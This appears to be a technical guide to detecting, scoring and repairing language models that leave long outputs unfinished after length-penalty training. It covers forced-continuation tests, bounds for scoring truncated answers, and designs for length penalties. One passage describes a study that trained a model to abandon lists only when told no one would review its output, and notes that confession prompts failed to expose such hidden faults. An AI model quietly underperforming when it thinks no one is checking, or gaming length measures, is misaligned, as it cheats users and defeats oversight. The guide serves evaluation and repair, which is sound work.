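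The other comparison used no reward. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on solutions that the model had finished naturally, and another on longer attempts that they had cut short before asking for the answer. All the solutions were correct and at most about 4,000 tokens long. With ample room for output, the first copy scored 83.0% on the AIME and the second scored 40.4%. The two sets probably differed in difficulty as well, since harder problems tend to need longer attempts. Still, the result shows that sample answers can teach a model to reason too briefly, so short outputs alone don't establish that a length penalty is the cause.

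### What each cause predicts

The table brings the steps together. It describes a model with one fault at a time, while a real model may have several.

| Manipulation | Truncation | Learned avoidance | Genuine difficulty | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more easy items | output ends at about the same token count each time | model ends the output with items missing | little change | all items present, but more contain mistakes |
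| Ask a hard question with a one-line answer | succeeds unless reasoning fills the cap | succeeds unless the model also avoids long reasoning | fails | usually succeeds, with occasional slips in the reasoning |
| Use a compact format with the same content | improves if the answer now fits | improves | no change | little change |
| Raise the output cap | improves | no change | no change | no change |
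| State a tighter limit, keep the cap ample | no change | may stop sooner | no change | no change |
| Check the stop code | cap reached | model ended the output | usually model ended the output | model ended the output |
| Make the model continue | finishes, given more room | finishes correctly | writes more without solving the problem | little left to add, though it may correct a slip |
| Test a copy trained without the penalty | no better, and worse if answers grow | finishes more often if the penalty caused the habit | same failures | similar error rate per item |

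No single row is enough. A compact format helps with both truncation and learned avoidance, for example, and the stop code separates them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests an assistant on four groups of 200 tasks, with an ample output cap and no stated length limit. The easy tasks ask for either one translation or 40. The hard tasks ask for a rota that satisfies many conflicting rules, written either as a grid of letters or in full sentences. A translation task passes if no item is missing and at least 90% of the items are right. A rota passes if it is complete and breaks no rule. The developer then makes the assistant continue its answers in the two groups that need long ones, the 40 translations and the full-sentence rotas.

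| Tasks | Short output | Long output | Lost to length | Long output after continuation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 62% | 34 points | 90% | 28 points |
| Hard | 55% | 30% | 25 points | 36% | 6 points |

Ordinary slips can't explain the loss on easy tasks. A model that gets 96% of single translations right, with independent errors, would pass about 98% of complete 40-item lists under this rule. The stop codes show no truncation, and continuation recovers 28 of the 34 lost points. If the results before and after continuation come from separate samples of answers, the 95% interval in percentage points is

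$$28 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{62 \times 38}{200} + \frac{90 \times 10}{200}}$$

or about 20 to 36. Most of the loss on easy tasks is therefore work that the model could do but left undone.

For the hard tasks, the same calculation gives an interval of about −3 to 15 points, so the gain of 6 could be chance. The developer can get a more precise estimate by continuing the same answers instead of sampling new ones. If continuation never turns a right answer wrong, the intervals narrow to about 22 to 34 points for easy tasks and 3 to 9 for hard ones. The gain on hard tasks now looks real, but it may still be unrelated to early stopping.

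Suppose the nudge after finished answers corrects 10 of the 90 wrong rotas in the short group, where the model had already completed the grid. At that rate, a second look would correct about 16 of the 140 failures in the long group. Continuation corrected only 12, so the 6-point gain is no evidence that the model had stopped too soon. On the long easy tasks, by contrast, continuation corrected 56 of 76 failures.

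The other 19 points lost on hard tasks remain unexplained. The model may make more mistakes when it writes the rota as sentences, or it may skip the necessary reasoning even when nudged. The developer would need the item counts and reasoning lengths to tell which.

So far, nothing in the example implicates the length penalty. The developer therefore runs the easy tasks on a copy trained without it. That copy passes 96% of the short tasks and 86% of the long ones, a loss of 10 points. The effect of the penalty is the difference between the two losses:

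$$(96 - 62) - (96 - 86) = 24 \text{ points}$$

The penalty accounts for 24 of the 34 points lost to length, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 33. The 28 points that continuation recovered measure how much unfinished work the model could have completed, whatever the cause, so the two figures need not match. If the penalty affected only early stopping, 4 of those 28 points come from another source, such as sample answers, and the remaining 6 of the 34 lost points come from faults that continuation can't fix. The developer can check this by continuing the unpenalised copy's answers, which should recover about 4 points.

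These intervals account for chance in the tasks and answers but not in training. Two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models, so the developer should train several pairs with different random seeds. Zavidnyi and colleagues used three seeds for each of six combinations of model and limit. In all 18 runs, the trained model did better than the original near the training limit and worse when the limit was much higher.

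### Try the test on a model that leaves lists unfinished

A test that finds no early stopping may be unable to detect it. Testers can check this with a positive control, a model they have deliberately trained to leave lists unfinished. The test should detect early stopping in this model but not in a matching one trained to finish its lists.

Kane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tasks with 8 to 14 simple items, such as sorting customer messages into categories. In some training examples, the model completed about 25% to 60% of the items and stopped, sometimes telling the user to do the rest and sometimes without comment. It learned to do this only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its responses. The researchers trained a control model on the same requests with complete answers. Each run took at most two and a half hours on one graphics processor, so a developer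 could copy the method with little compute.

This pair can show whether the item counts and forced continuation work, but not whether the test detects avoidance of long outputs, because the model stops in response to the system prompt and its lists are short. The model also learned to stop from examples, not from a length penalty. A closer control would be one copy trained to finish lists of up to 10 items but abandon lists of 30 or more, and a matching copy trained to finish both. A third copy, trained with a deliberately harsh length penalty, would show whether the test also detects avoidance learned from reward.

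### What an outsider can conclude

A tester can learn quite a lot about a commercial assistant without access to its training. Stop codes and token counts can rule out truncation. Repeated easy items show whether the model leaves out work it can do, and a follow-up message shows whether it will finish when asked. The tester can also vary the stated limit and the system prompt to see whether either affects how often the model leaves work unfinished. The tester might then report, "The model stopped early on 38% of long lists and completed most of them when asked to continue."

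The tester can't conclude that a length penalty caused the avoidance. Comparing an older and a newer version of the assistant doesn't help much, because the developer will usually have changed the data, the reward and the system around the model together. If continuation fails, the tester can't even tell avoidance from difficulty, since the Qwen model trained with a limit didn't recover its earlier performance either.

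Asking the model for its reasons cannot replace this test. Kane and colleagues used ten prompts designed to make their models reveal trained faults. Some of the prompts began a confession for the model to complete. The models with hidden faults and the controls gave revealing answers at about the same rate, so a control's confession to stopping early would have looked much like a real one.

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which allows another test. Kane and colleagues trained a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of a fault, and found that a model that already had the fault in hidden form picked it up more readily. For unfinished lists, the difference was clearest when they trained 10% to 50% of the weights. But even the model with the hidden habit learned to leave lists unfinished poorly compared with the other faults, and they haven't measured how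 often the method gives a false alarm. The method also wouldn't reveal which kind of training had produced the habit.

With an open model, an outsider can train two copies, one with a length penalty and one without. If only the penalised copy starts leaving lists unfinished, the outsider has evidence that such a penalty can cause the fault in this model. Outsiders seldom see the training records they would need to establish whether the original developer's penalty caused it.

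## Scoring answers when some are cut off

Some answers may hit even a generous output cap, and the tester then has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It finishes 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and the cap cuts off the other 40. Accuracy is 80% among the finished answers and 48% across all the tasks. With more room, the 40 cut-off answers might all have been wrong or all been right, so the score across all the tasks could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%.

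The right score for a user who works under this cap is 48%, because a truncated answer is a failure for that user. A developer who wants to know how well the model could do with a higher cap needs the whole range. The 80% figure would be accurate for that purpose only if the truncated answers would have been right as often as the finished ones.

### Truncated answers as unknown outcomes

Statisticians call an observation censored when measurement stops before the outcome is known. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats truncated answers the same way. One example asks for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found it in 1,478 tokens on one attempt. On another, it made an arithmetic slip and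 gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. On a third, it was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token cap. It had reached 43 and might well have got to 97, so marking that answer wrong would record a mistake the model hadn't made.

With $R$ right answers and $T$ truncated ones among $N$ tasks, the bounds are

$$\frac{R}{N} \;\le\; \text{accuracy with more room} \;\le\; \frac{R+T}{N}$$

These bounds depend on the assumption that a higher cap wouldn't change answers that had already finished. They also leave out sampling error, which would widen the range in the example to about 38% to 94%.

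If few answers are truncated, the bounds on accuracy are narrow. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences, reports 185 truncated answers out of 8,640 for one model. The model's accuracy was 83.5% if the truncated answers count as wrong and 85.6% if they count as right. Among finished answers, it was 85.3%.

The same test also scored tasks in groups of six, and a group passed only if all six answers were right. The pass rate was 34.9% over all 1,440 groups, and could have been at most 36.5%, even if every truncated answer had been right. Leaving out the 144 groups with a truncated answer raised the rate to 38.7%, which is higher than that maximum. In 120 of those groups, a finished answer was wrong, so the group would have failed even if the truncated answers had been right. Similarly, if a 40-item list can have at most four mistakes and the model has made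 five when the cap cuts it off, the list has already failed.

A higher cap usually narrows the bounds. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of truncated answers from 9.6% to 3.2%. Almost all the responses in which the software had found no final answer at the lower cap turned out to have been truncated. But a higher cap doesn't always help. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), one model had 4,096 tokens for each of 50 maths problems, and 22% of its attempts still hit the cap. Its attempts tended to be either short or very long, with 22 finishing in under 750 tokens and 11 running past 4,000.

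Some truncated answers would never have finished. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) checked how much truncation could have shifted its scores, and traced the largest possible shift to one model that got stuck in a loop generating accent marks. The upper bound gives such answers too much credit. Reading a sample of the truncated answers will show how common these loops are.

### Why finished answers can flatter a model

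Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. One model finishes only the easy tasks and gets 48 right. Another finishes everything and gets 48 easy tasks and 25 hard ones right. Among finished answers, the first scores 96% and the second 73%, although the second solved 25 more tasks. This comparison suffers from selection bias because the first model's finished answers are all to easy tasks. The same bias can mislead within a single training run. In the Skywork experiment, for example, the accuracy of finished answers fell while overall accuracy rose.

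In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school-level maths with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on and a cap of 512 tokens, the model finished only 37.4% of its answers, but 99.0% of those were right. With reasoning off, it finished nearly all of them and scored 93.1%. Comparing only finished answers would favour reasoning, even though overall accuracy with reasoning on was only 56.9%. At 256 tokens, the model finished just 1.4% of its answers with reasoning on, all of them correct.

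The scoring software raised even the 56.9% somewhat by picking out a likely result, such as the last number, when an answer was truncated. Its pick was right 31.8% of the time. Testers who use such a rule should report those answers separately, since the model never presented the number as its result.

The results that Jiang and colleagues report for two models show how the choice of figure changes a comparison. Each model gave 13,870 answers to competition maths problems with a cap of 4,096 tokens:

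| Model | Right | Wrong | Truncated | Accuracy, finished answers | Accuracy, all answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 97.7% | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 12,115 | 1,625 | 130 | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.3% |

Under this cap, the two models are almost equally useful. Qwen3 14B fails mainly by giving wrong answers, which a higher cap wouldn't fix, while Qwen3.5 9B fails mainly by running out of tokens. Based on the bounds, Qwen3.5 9B could score almost ten points above Qwen3 14B with a higher cap, and at most slightly below it.

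It would be a mistake to assume that truncated answers would have been right as often as finished ones. Jiang and colleagues estimated how likely an unfinished answer is to end correctly or incorrectly at each length. For every model, the rate of correct endings rose early and then declined. For several models, including Qwen3 14B, answers that ran long enough became more likely to end wrong than right. The estimates stop at the cap, so they don't show what would have happened beyond it.

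### A scoring sheet for completeness

A single helpfulness score has a similar problem, because it combines how much the assistant did with how well it did it. Ma and Liu scored answers partly by whether they mentioned the expected concepts. When they asked for at least eight challenges, GPT-4o listed five and still got 0.90 out of 1 on that measure.

A scoring sheet with five separate entries avoids this. The table applies one to two invented answers to the shopkeeper's request, both given with plenty of room under the cap:

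| Entry | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Items requested | 40 | 40 |
| Items delivered | 31 | 24 |
| Delivered items that are correct | 30 (97%) | 23 (96%) |
| Reason for ending | model ended the output | model ended the output |
| Said that work was missing | no | yes, listed descriptions 25 to 40 |

Someone who checked only the quality of the translations would rate the two answers about equally. Answer A has more of the requested items correct, 75% against 58%, but a shopkeeper who uploads it without counting will publish a catalogue with nine products missing. Answer B covers fewer products and still counts as an early stop, but the shopkeeper knows exactly what to ask for next.

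The disclosure matters most when nobody will check the output, and less when software counts the items anyway. Because its value depends on the use, it's best to keep the entries separate or, if a single score is unavoidable, to fix the weights before looking at any results.

The last entry needs a strict rule. "And so on" shouldn't count as disclosure, because the user can't tell from it which items are missing. A false claim that all 40 items are present should have its own code, since it is worse than not mentioning the missing items.

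If the cap had cut off answer B after the same 24 items, the first three entries would be identical. The fourth would record truncation, and the fifth would be blank because the answer ended before the model could comment. The remaining 16 items would be unknown, so the share of correct items could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

### Judges who favour long or short answers

Filling in a scoring sheet takes effort, so many evaluations instead have a person or a model choose the better of two answers. If the judge tends to favour long answers, a padded answer can beat a concise one that is just as useful. A preference for short answers can let an incomplete answer beat a complete one.

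AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), developers could raise this win rate just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) was an attempt to fix that. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates the preference with the length difference removed. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

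The correction didn't entirely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length, and proposes stating one in the instruction.

A correction for length can also hide missing work. In simplified form, the regression is

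$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,d$$

where $P$ is the chance that the judge prefers the first answer, $d$ is how many thousand tokens longer it is, and $a$ is the model's advantage at equal length. Suppose one assistant translates all 40 descriptions and another stops at 12, with equally good translations. The complete answer is 4,200 tokens longer, and the judge prefers it 90% of the time. If longer answers in the data win only because they are more complete, the regression can fit this with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.52$. Setting $d$ to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50%, and the 28 missing translations have vanished from the score. The regression can't distinguish them from padding, because both appear only as length.

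A more recent practice is to print the length beside the score. Li and colleagues do this for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, another chat benchmark. They tested the model before training, after ordinary GRPO with a reward model, and after GRPO with a penalty that multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

| Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6, 1,139 tokens | 40.1, 737 tokens |
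| GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 tokens | 33.9, 1,993 tokens |
| GRPO with length penalty | 85.9, 1,377 tokens | 44.1, 859 tokens |

Ordinary GRPO made the answers more than twice as long, and the model's score rose sharply on one benchmark and fell on the other. A developer who used only one benchmark could have concluded either that training helped or that it hurt. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both, so the benchmarks don't always disagree. The token counts show the change in length, but a short average could mean either less padding or fewer items, and only counting the items can show which.

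### Correcting a rate for detector error

In a large test, a model often has to fill in some entries, such as whether an assistant disclosed missing work or complained about length. Its mistakes then distort the reported rate. Suppose the detector flags a share $t$ of the traces that really contain a complaint and a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $\pi$, the observed rate is

$$p = t\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)$$

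and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, using examples with known true labels to estimate the error rates.

The judges in *Lost in Context* had a false-positive rate of 21.2% and a false-negative rate of 20.0% when compared with people, so $f = 0.212$ and $t = 0.80$. An observed rate of 40% then implies a true rate of about 32%:

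$$\frac{0.40 - 0.212}{0.80 - 0.212} \approx 0.32$$

An observed rate of 10% gives an estimated true rate of −19%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. A detector with these error rates would flag about 21% of traces even if none contained a complaint, so an observed 10% can't be distinguished from a true rate of zero.

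The 32% is also very uncertain because the error rates come from only 50 traces. If about 33 of those were free of complaints, as the published percentages suggest, and the 40% comes from 200 new traces, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 54%. A better detector makes a large difference. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that looked for similar review comments had a false-positive rate of 3% and found 87% of the true matches. With those error rates, an observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of about 8%.

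All of this assumes that the error rates carry over to the traces being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance when someone reuses error rates for a different model. *Lost in Context* gives reason to doubt it. The error rates come from a panel of six judges on a random sample of traces, while the published shares of failures with a complaint come from a single judge. Applying the correction to those shares raises Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 73% to 89%, but gives negative values for three of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share was only 5.1% of roughly 100 failures, too far below the panel's false-alarm rate of 21.2% for chance to be a plausible explanation. The single judge probably raised fewer false alarms than the panel, at least on that model's failures, so the corrected figures for the other models aren't reliable either.

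It is safest to have people label a random sample of the traces being tested, separately for each model. Adding more judge models doesn't replace those labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can be related in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%.

The labels must also use the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service agents that handle transactions, warns against correcting a rate per turn with an error rate measured per type of fault. Likewise, an error rate per answer can't correct a rate per list item. The study's judge reported no faults in one batch, although it caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. The formula can't scale up an observed rate of zero, so only human labels could show how many faults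 the judge had missed.

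## Setting the penalty and repairing a model that stops early

To set a length penalty safely, a developer first needs to know how much a model gains from longer answers. The best way to measure this is to train a copy without the penalty and run it on tasks of varying difficulty under several output limits. The success rates below are invented, and for simplicity every answer in the example uses its full output limit.

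| Difficulty | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Medium | 55% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Hard | 5% | 12% | 30% | 50% |

Applying the break-even rule to these figures gives a maximum penalty. On hard tasks, going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises the success rate by 20 points, which justifies a penalty of up to 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. On medium tasks, going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raises it by 9 points, which justifies up to 0.0225. For three penalty rates, the next table gives the length that maximizes reward and the success rate at that length, assuming the penalty applies to right and wrong answers alike.

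| Charge per 1,000 tokens | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 tokens, 94% | 8,000 tokens, 84% | 16,000 tokens, 50% |
| 0.03 | 2,000 tokens, 94% | 4,000 tokens, 75% | 8,000 tokens, 30% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 tokens, 94% | 4,000 tokens, 75% | 2,000 tokens, 5% |

Raising the penalty from 0.02 to 0.03 doesn't shorten answers to easy tasks any further, but it lowers success on hard tasks by 20 points. At 0.05, guessing quickly earns the most reward on hard tasks. The developer has to decide which hard tasks are worth finishing and keep the penalty below the break-even rate for those tasks. Half that rate, about 0.011 here, leaves room for measurement error and still shortens answers to easy tasks. These rates apply only if the training program doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

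Training a separate copy takes a lot of compute, although the copy can later serve as one of a pair of checkpoints. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, used a method that takes less compute and gives a rough estimate. They took a 7-billion-parameter model's finished reasoning on MATH500, kept only the first part, and added a sentence telling the model to answer. With 75% of the reasoning, the model kept over 90% of its originally correct answers. With half, it kept about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. A developer would need to repeat this for each level of difficulty, because an average over easy and hard problems hides the differences between them.

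The method doesn't work for the shopkeeper's catalogue, where the text itself is what the shopkeeper needs. For such jobs, the developer can work out the required length in advance and penalize only the tokens beyond it.

### Watching the training run

Average length and average reward can look normal while a model stops early on its hardest tasks. The developer should log the success, truncation and early-stop rates separately for each difficulty level, and log the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers to hard tasks get shorter while success falls, the model may be learning to stop early. It helps to decide before training how to respond, such as by halving the penalty if success on hard tasks stays three points below that of the unpenalised copy for two checks in a row.

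In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and calls to outside software. From step 150 onwards, they tested it every 50 steps on problems held back from each source, and kept the version from step 250 because it had the best average.

Tests on held-out problems like those used in training can detect a fall in accuracy, but they won't detect a habit of abandoning long lists if the training had no long lists. The developer also needs to test the model on kinds of long task left out of training, such as catalogues, rotas and file-wide edits, including some longer than any in the training. The refined penalties below lack this evidence, because their published results mostly cover problems with a short final answer, plus some programming.

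Reading a sample of outputs also helps, because a model can lower its measured length without doing less work or writing more concisely. For example, a counter that splits text at spaces would count a paragraph of Chinese as only a few words.

### Penalties that ease off on hard problems

A single rate suits some tasks better than others, so several teams have made the charge depend on difficulty. Pardinas and colleagues begin with a buffer like the one in *DAPO*. Their limit is 16,000 tokens, and the charge starts at 14,000:

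$$P(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le 14{,}000 \\ \dfrac{14{,}000 - L}{2{,}000} & \text{if } 14{,}000 < L \le 16{,}000 \end{cases}$$

$$R = c + \lambda P(L), \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if it is wrong or truncated} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the solve rate, the share of the eight answers sampled for a problem that are correct. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses 0.5 if all eight are correct, but about 0.06 if it is the only correct one.

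This relief from the length penalty doesn't apply to the hardest problems. A truncated answer always receives the full penalty, which stops the model from using its whole token allowance. A problem that needs more than 16,000 tokens therefore gets no relief. A problem on which all eight attempts fail gets none either. In both cases, an attempt that stops before 14,000 tokens gets a higher reward than one that continues past that point.

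Pardinas and colleagues also trained a copy with a fixed penalty ($\lambda = 1$ throughout), keeping the starting model, data and training method the same. They tested both with room for 32,000 tokens:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens |
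| Fixed penalty | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens |
| Difficulty-aware penalty | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

The copy trained with the difficulty-aware penalty did better on all four tests and used a modest number of extra tokens. On the six AIME problems that were hardest for the fixed-penalty copy, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. Correct answers to these problems averaged about 23,000 tokens, so the model could still produce answers much longer than its training limit.

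These six problems contributed only about 2.4 of the 6.6 points gained on the AIME. Five problems of middling difficulty contributed about 5.4, and the 19 easiest reduced the total by a little over one. The gain on the hardest group may also be slightly inflated, because Pardinas and colleagues sorted the problems by the fixed-penalty copy's results, and some may have landed in that group because the copy was unlucky on them. They trained no copy without a penalty, so the experiment shows that the new penalty gives higher scores than the fixed one, but not whether it lowers scores compared with no penalty.

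Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length itself as a sign of difficulty. Their powered length penalty gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks as they get longer:

$$R = c\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, one of the settings Ling and colleagues used, a correct answer of 300 tokens gets a reward of 1.23 and one of 600 gets 1.16. Answers of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens get 1.05 and 1.04. Extra tokens therefore lower the reward substantially when an answer is short and hardly at all when it is long. Like the linear penalty, this formula needs a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and Ling and colleagues used one.

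They trained on school-level problems only, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and averaged three runs. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | GSM8K (school level) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 89.2%, 226 tokens | 90.7%, 2,329 tokens | 48.7%, 9,721 tokens |
| Powered length penalty | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens |

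Accuracy held up on the AIME but fell by 2.5 points on the school problems, where answers became 87% shorter. Easy problems also lost more accuracy in several earlier experiments. The formula suits long, easy jobs rather well, since a correct 6,000-token catalogue would receive only about 0.04 less reward than a correct 1,800-token output.

### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

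Charging only correct answers requires a grader that marks each answer right or wrong. For open-ended work with scores in between, Li and colleagues, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $r$ by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha L / \bar{L}}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the mean length of the group. An answer with a task reward of zero earns nothing at any length, and the better an answer is, the more it gains from being short.

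This formula is useful for itemised jobs because it still rewards the model for completing each further item. Suppose the reward before the penalty is the share of descriptions translated, and each takes 150 tokens. That reward grows in proportion to length, while the divisor grows more slowly because of the 1 in it, so each further description raises the final reward, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Under a linear penalty with a high enough rate, the model would get the most reward by stopping after the first description or before it.

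The protection disappears if the reward model scores partial work too highly. Suppose a group contains a complete translation of 6,000 tokens that scores 1 and a partial one of 1,800 tokens that scores 0.8. The partial translation gets a higher reward once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.26. Before using this penalty, the developer should therefore check how the reward model scores deliberately shortened answers.

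Li and colleagues compared it with other penalties and with ordinary GRPO after 800 steps of training:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Hard cutoff at 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Hard cutoff at 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
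| Multiplicative penalty | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

Because this comparison includes a copy trained without a penalty, it is better evidence that a penalty need not reduce accuracy. The three-point gain on the AIME is about one problem, which is too small to show that the penalty improved the model. Arora and Zanette's penalty scored much worse on MATH500 here than in their own experiments, where they had removed the division by the standard deviation, which may explain the difference. The cutoffs lowered AIME scores by six to nine points, whereas *DLER* raised a small model's score with a limit of 4,000 tokens and a better optimiser.

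### Letting the charge adjust itself

A developer may find it easier to choose an average length than a rate. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, set a target $N$ and let the training program adjust the charge $\lambda$ until answers meet it on average. A correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −1. The program then subtracts

$$\lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{L}{N} - 1\right)$$

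and keeps the result between −1 and 1. After each batch, it updates the charge:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{N} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the batch's mean length, and $\eta$ controls how fast the penalty weight changes. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a mean of 6,000 and $\eta = 0.005$, a weight of 0.1 rises to 0.1025. If the mean falls below the target, the weight decreases. The penalty lowers the reward only for correct answers, because wrong answers already receive the minimum. *LACONIC* (2026) updates its weight in the same way but penalizes length differently during training.

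The table compares an adjustable charge with a fixed one. Changes are relative to the original models and averaged over four maths competitions.

| Model and target | Fixed charge | Adjustable charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 points, 58% fewer tokens | +0.8 points, 63% fewer tokens |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | −2.1 points, 18% fewer tokens | −1.0 points, 26% fewer tokens |
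| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | −5.7 points, 38% fewer tokens | −5.5 points, 38% fewer tokens |

The adjustable penalty helped with the first two targets, but the larger model still did worse when the target was too low. At 8,000 tokens, that model lost eight points on the 2025 AIME and under three on the easier AMC. The penalty depends on the average length of all answers, not on the success rate, so it keeps rising while that average exceeds the target, even if hard problems need longer answers. Developers who use this method still have to measure how the success rate changes with answer length before choosing the target.

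### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Several of these designs don't reward wrong answers for being short. Han and colleagues tested that choice. Their method trains a model on complete attempts and on copies of those attempts that they cut short, forcing the model to answer. It also rewards brevity among correct answers. In one variation, wrong answers could earn that reward too.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Average length |
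|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% | 4,765 tokens |
| Brevity reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 tokens |
| Brevity reward for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 tokens |

Restricting the reward made answers shorter and more often right. Oddly, rewarding every short answer barely shortened the model's answers, although the break-even rule would predict quick guesses. Han and colleagues suggest that the model received conflicting signals, because a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one.

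Other results from the same experiment are also hard to explain. With the weight on brevity raised to 1.5, answers averaged 4,482 tokens, longer than the 3,974 with no brevity reward at all. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be large. The experiment still supports rewarding brevity only in correct answers, as do the break-even calculations, but it doesn't confirm why this works.

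These papers use different models and data, so we can't use their results to rank the four penalties. If the grader marks answers right or wrong, penalizing correct answers for length in proportion to the solve rate is a sensible start. If the grader scores open-ended work on a scale, the multiplicative form is easier to justify.

### Repairing a model that already stops early

Further reward training with a higher length limit is the best-supported repair. In the Skywork experiments, it restored longer reasoning and improved accuracy after a stage with a short limit. A developer who can still train the model should try this first, with long tasks in the training data and full reward for complete answers.

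Fine-tuning on complete answers takes fewer resources. It has lengthened the output of models that wrote too little, but nobody appears to have tested it on a model known to have learned early stopping from a length penalty. Fine-tuning on Hanoi solutions without complaints about length gives reason for caution, because it reduced complaints far more than it raised accuracy. The examples should include long jobs finished in full and short requests answered briefly, or the model may just learn to write more. The developer should then repeat the forced-continuation test, because forcing the model to continue would recover little if the repair had worked.

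Telling the model its true allowance is easy, and Cognition's experience with a larger context window suggests that it can help. But the model also has to know how much the job requires. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, could judge this. They recorded complete runs on four kinds of task, replayed each run up to a given point, and told the model what it had used so far. The model then had to estimate a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible.

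In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. This is the opposite of context anxiety, so a model's errors about its budget evidently depend on the setting. Even after fine-tuning and reward training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave a range that contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. It therefore seems safer for the software to calculate the required length and state it along with the available budget, for example that the job needs about 6,000 tokens and 32,000 are available. This is plausible but untested as a repair for learned avoidance.

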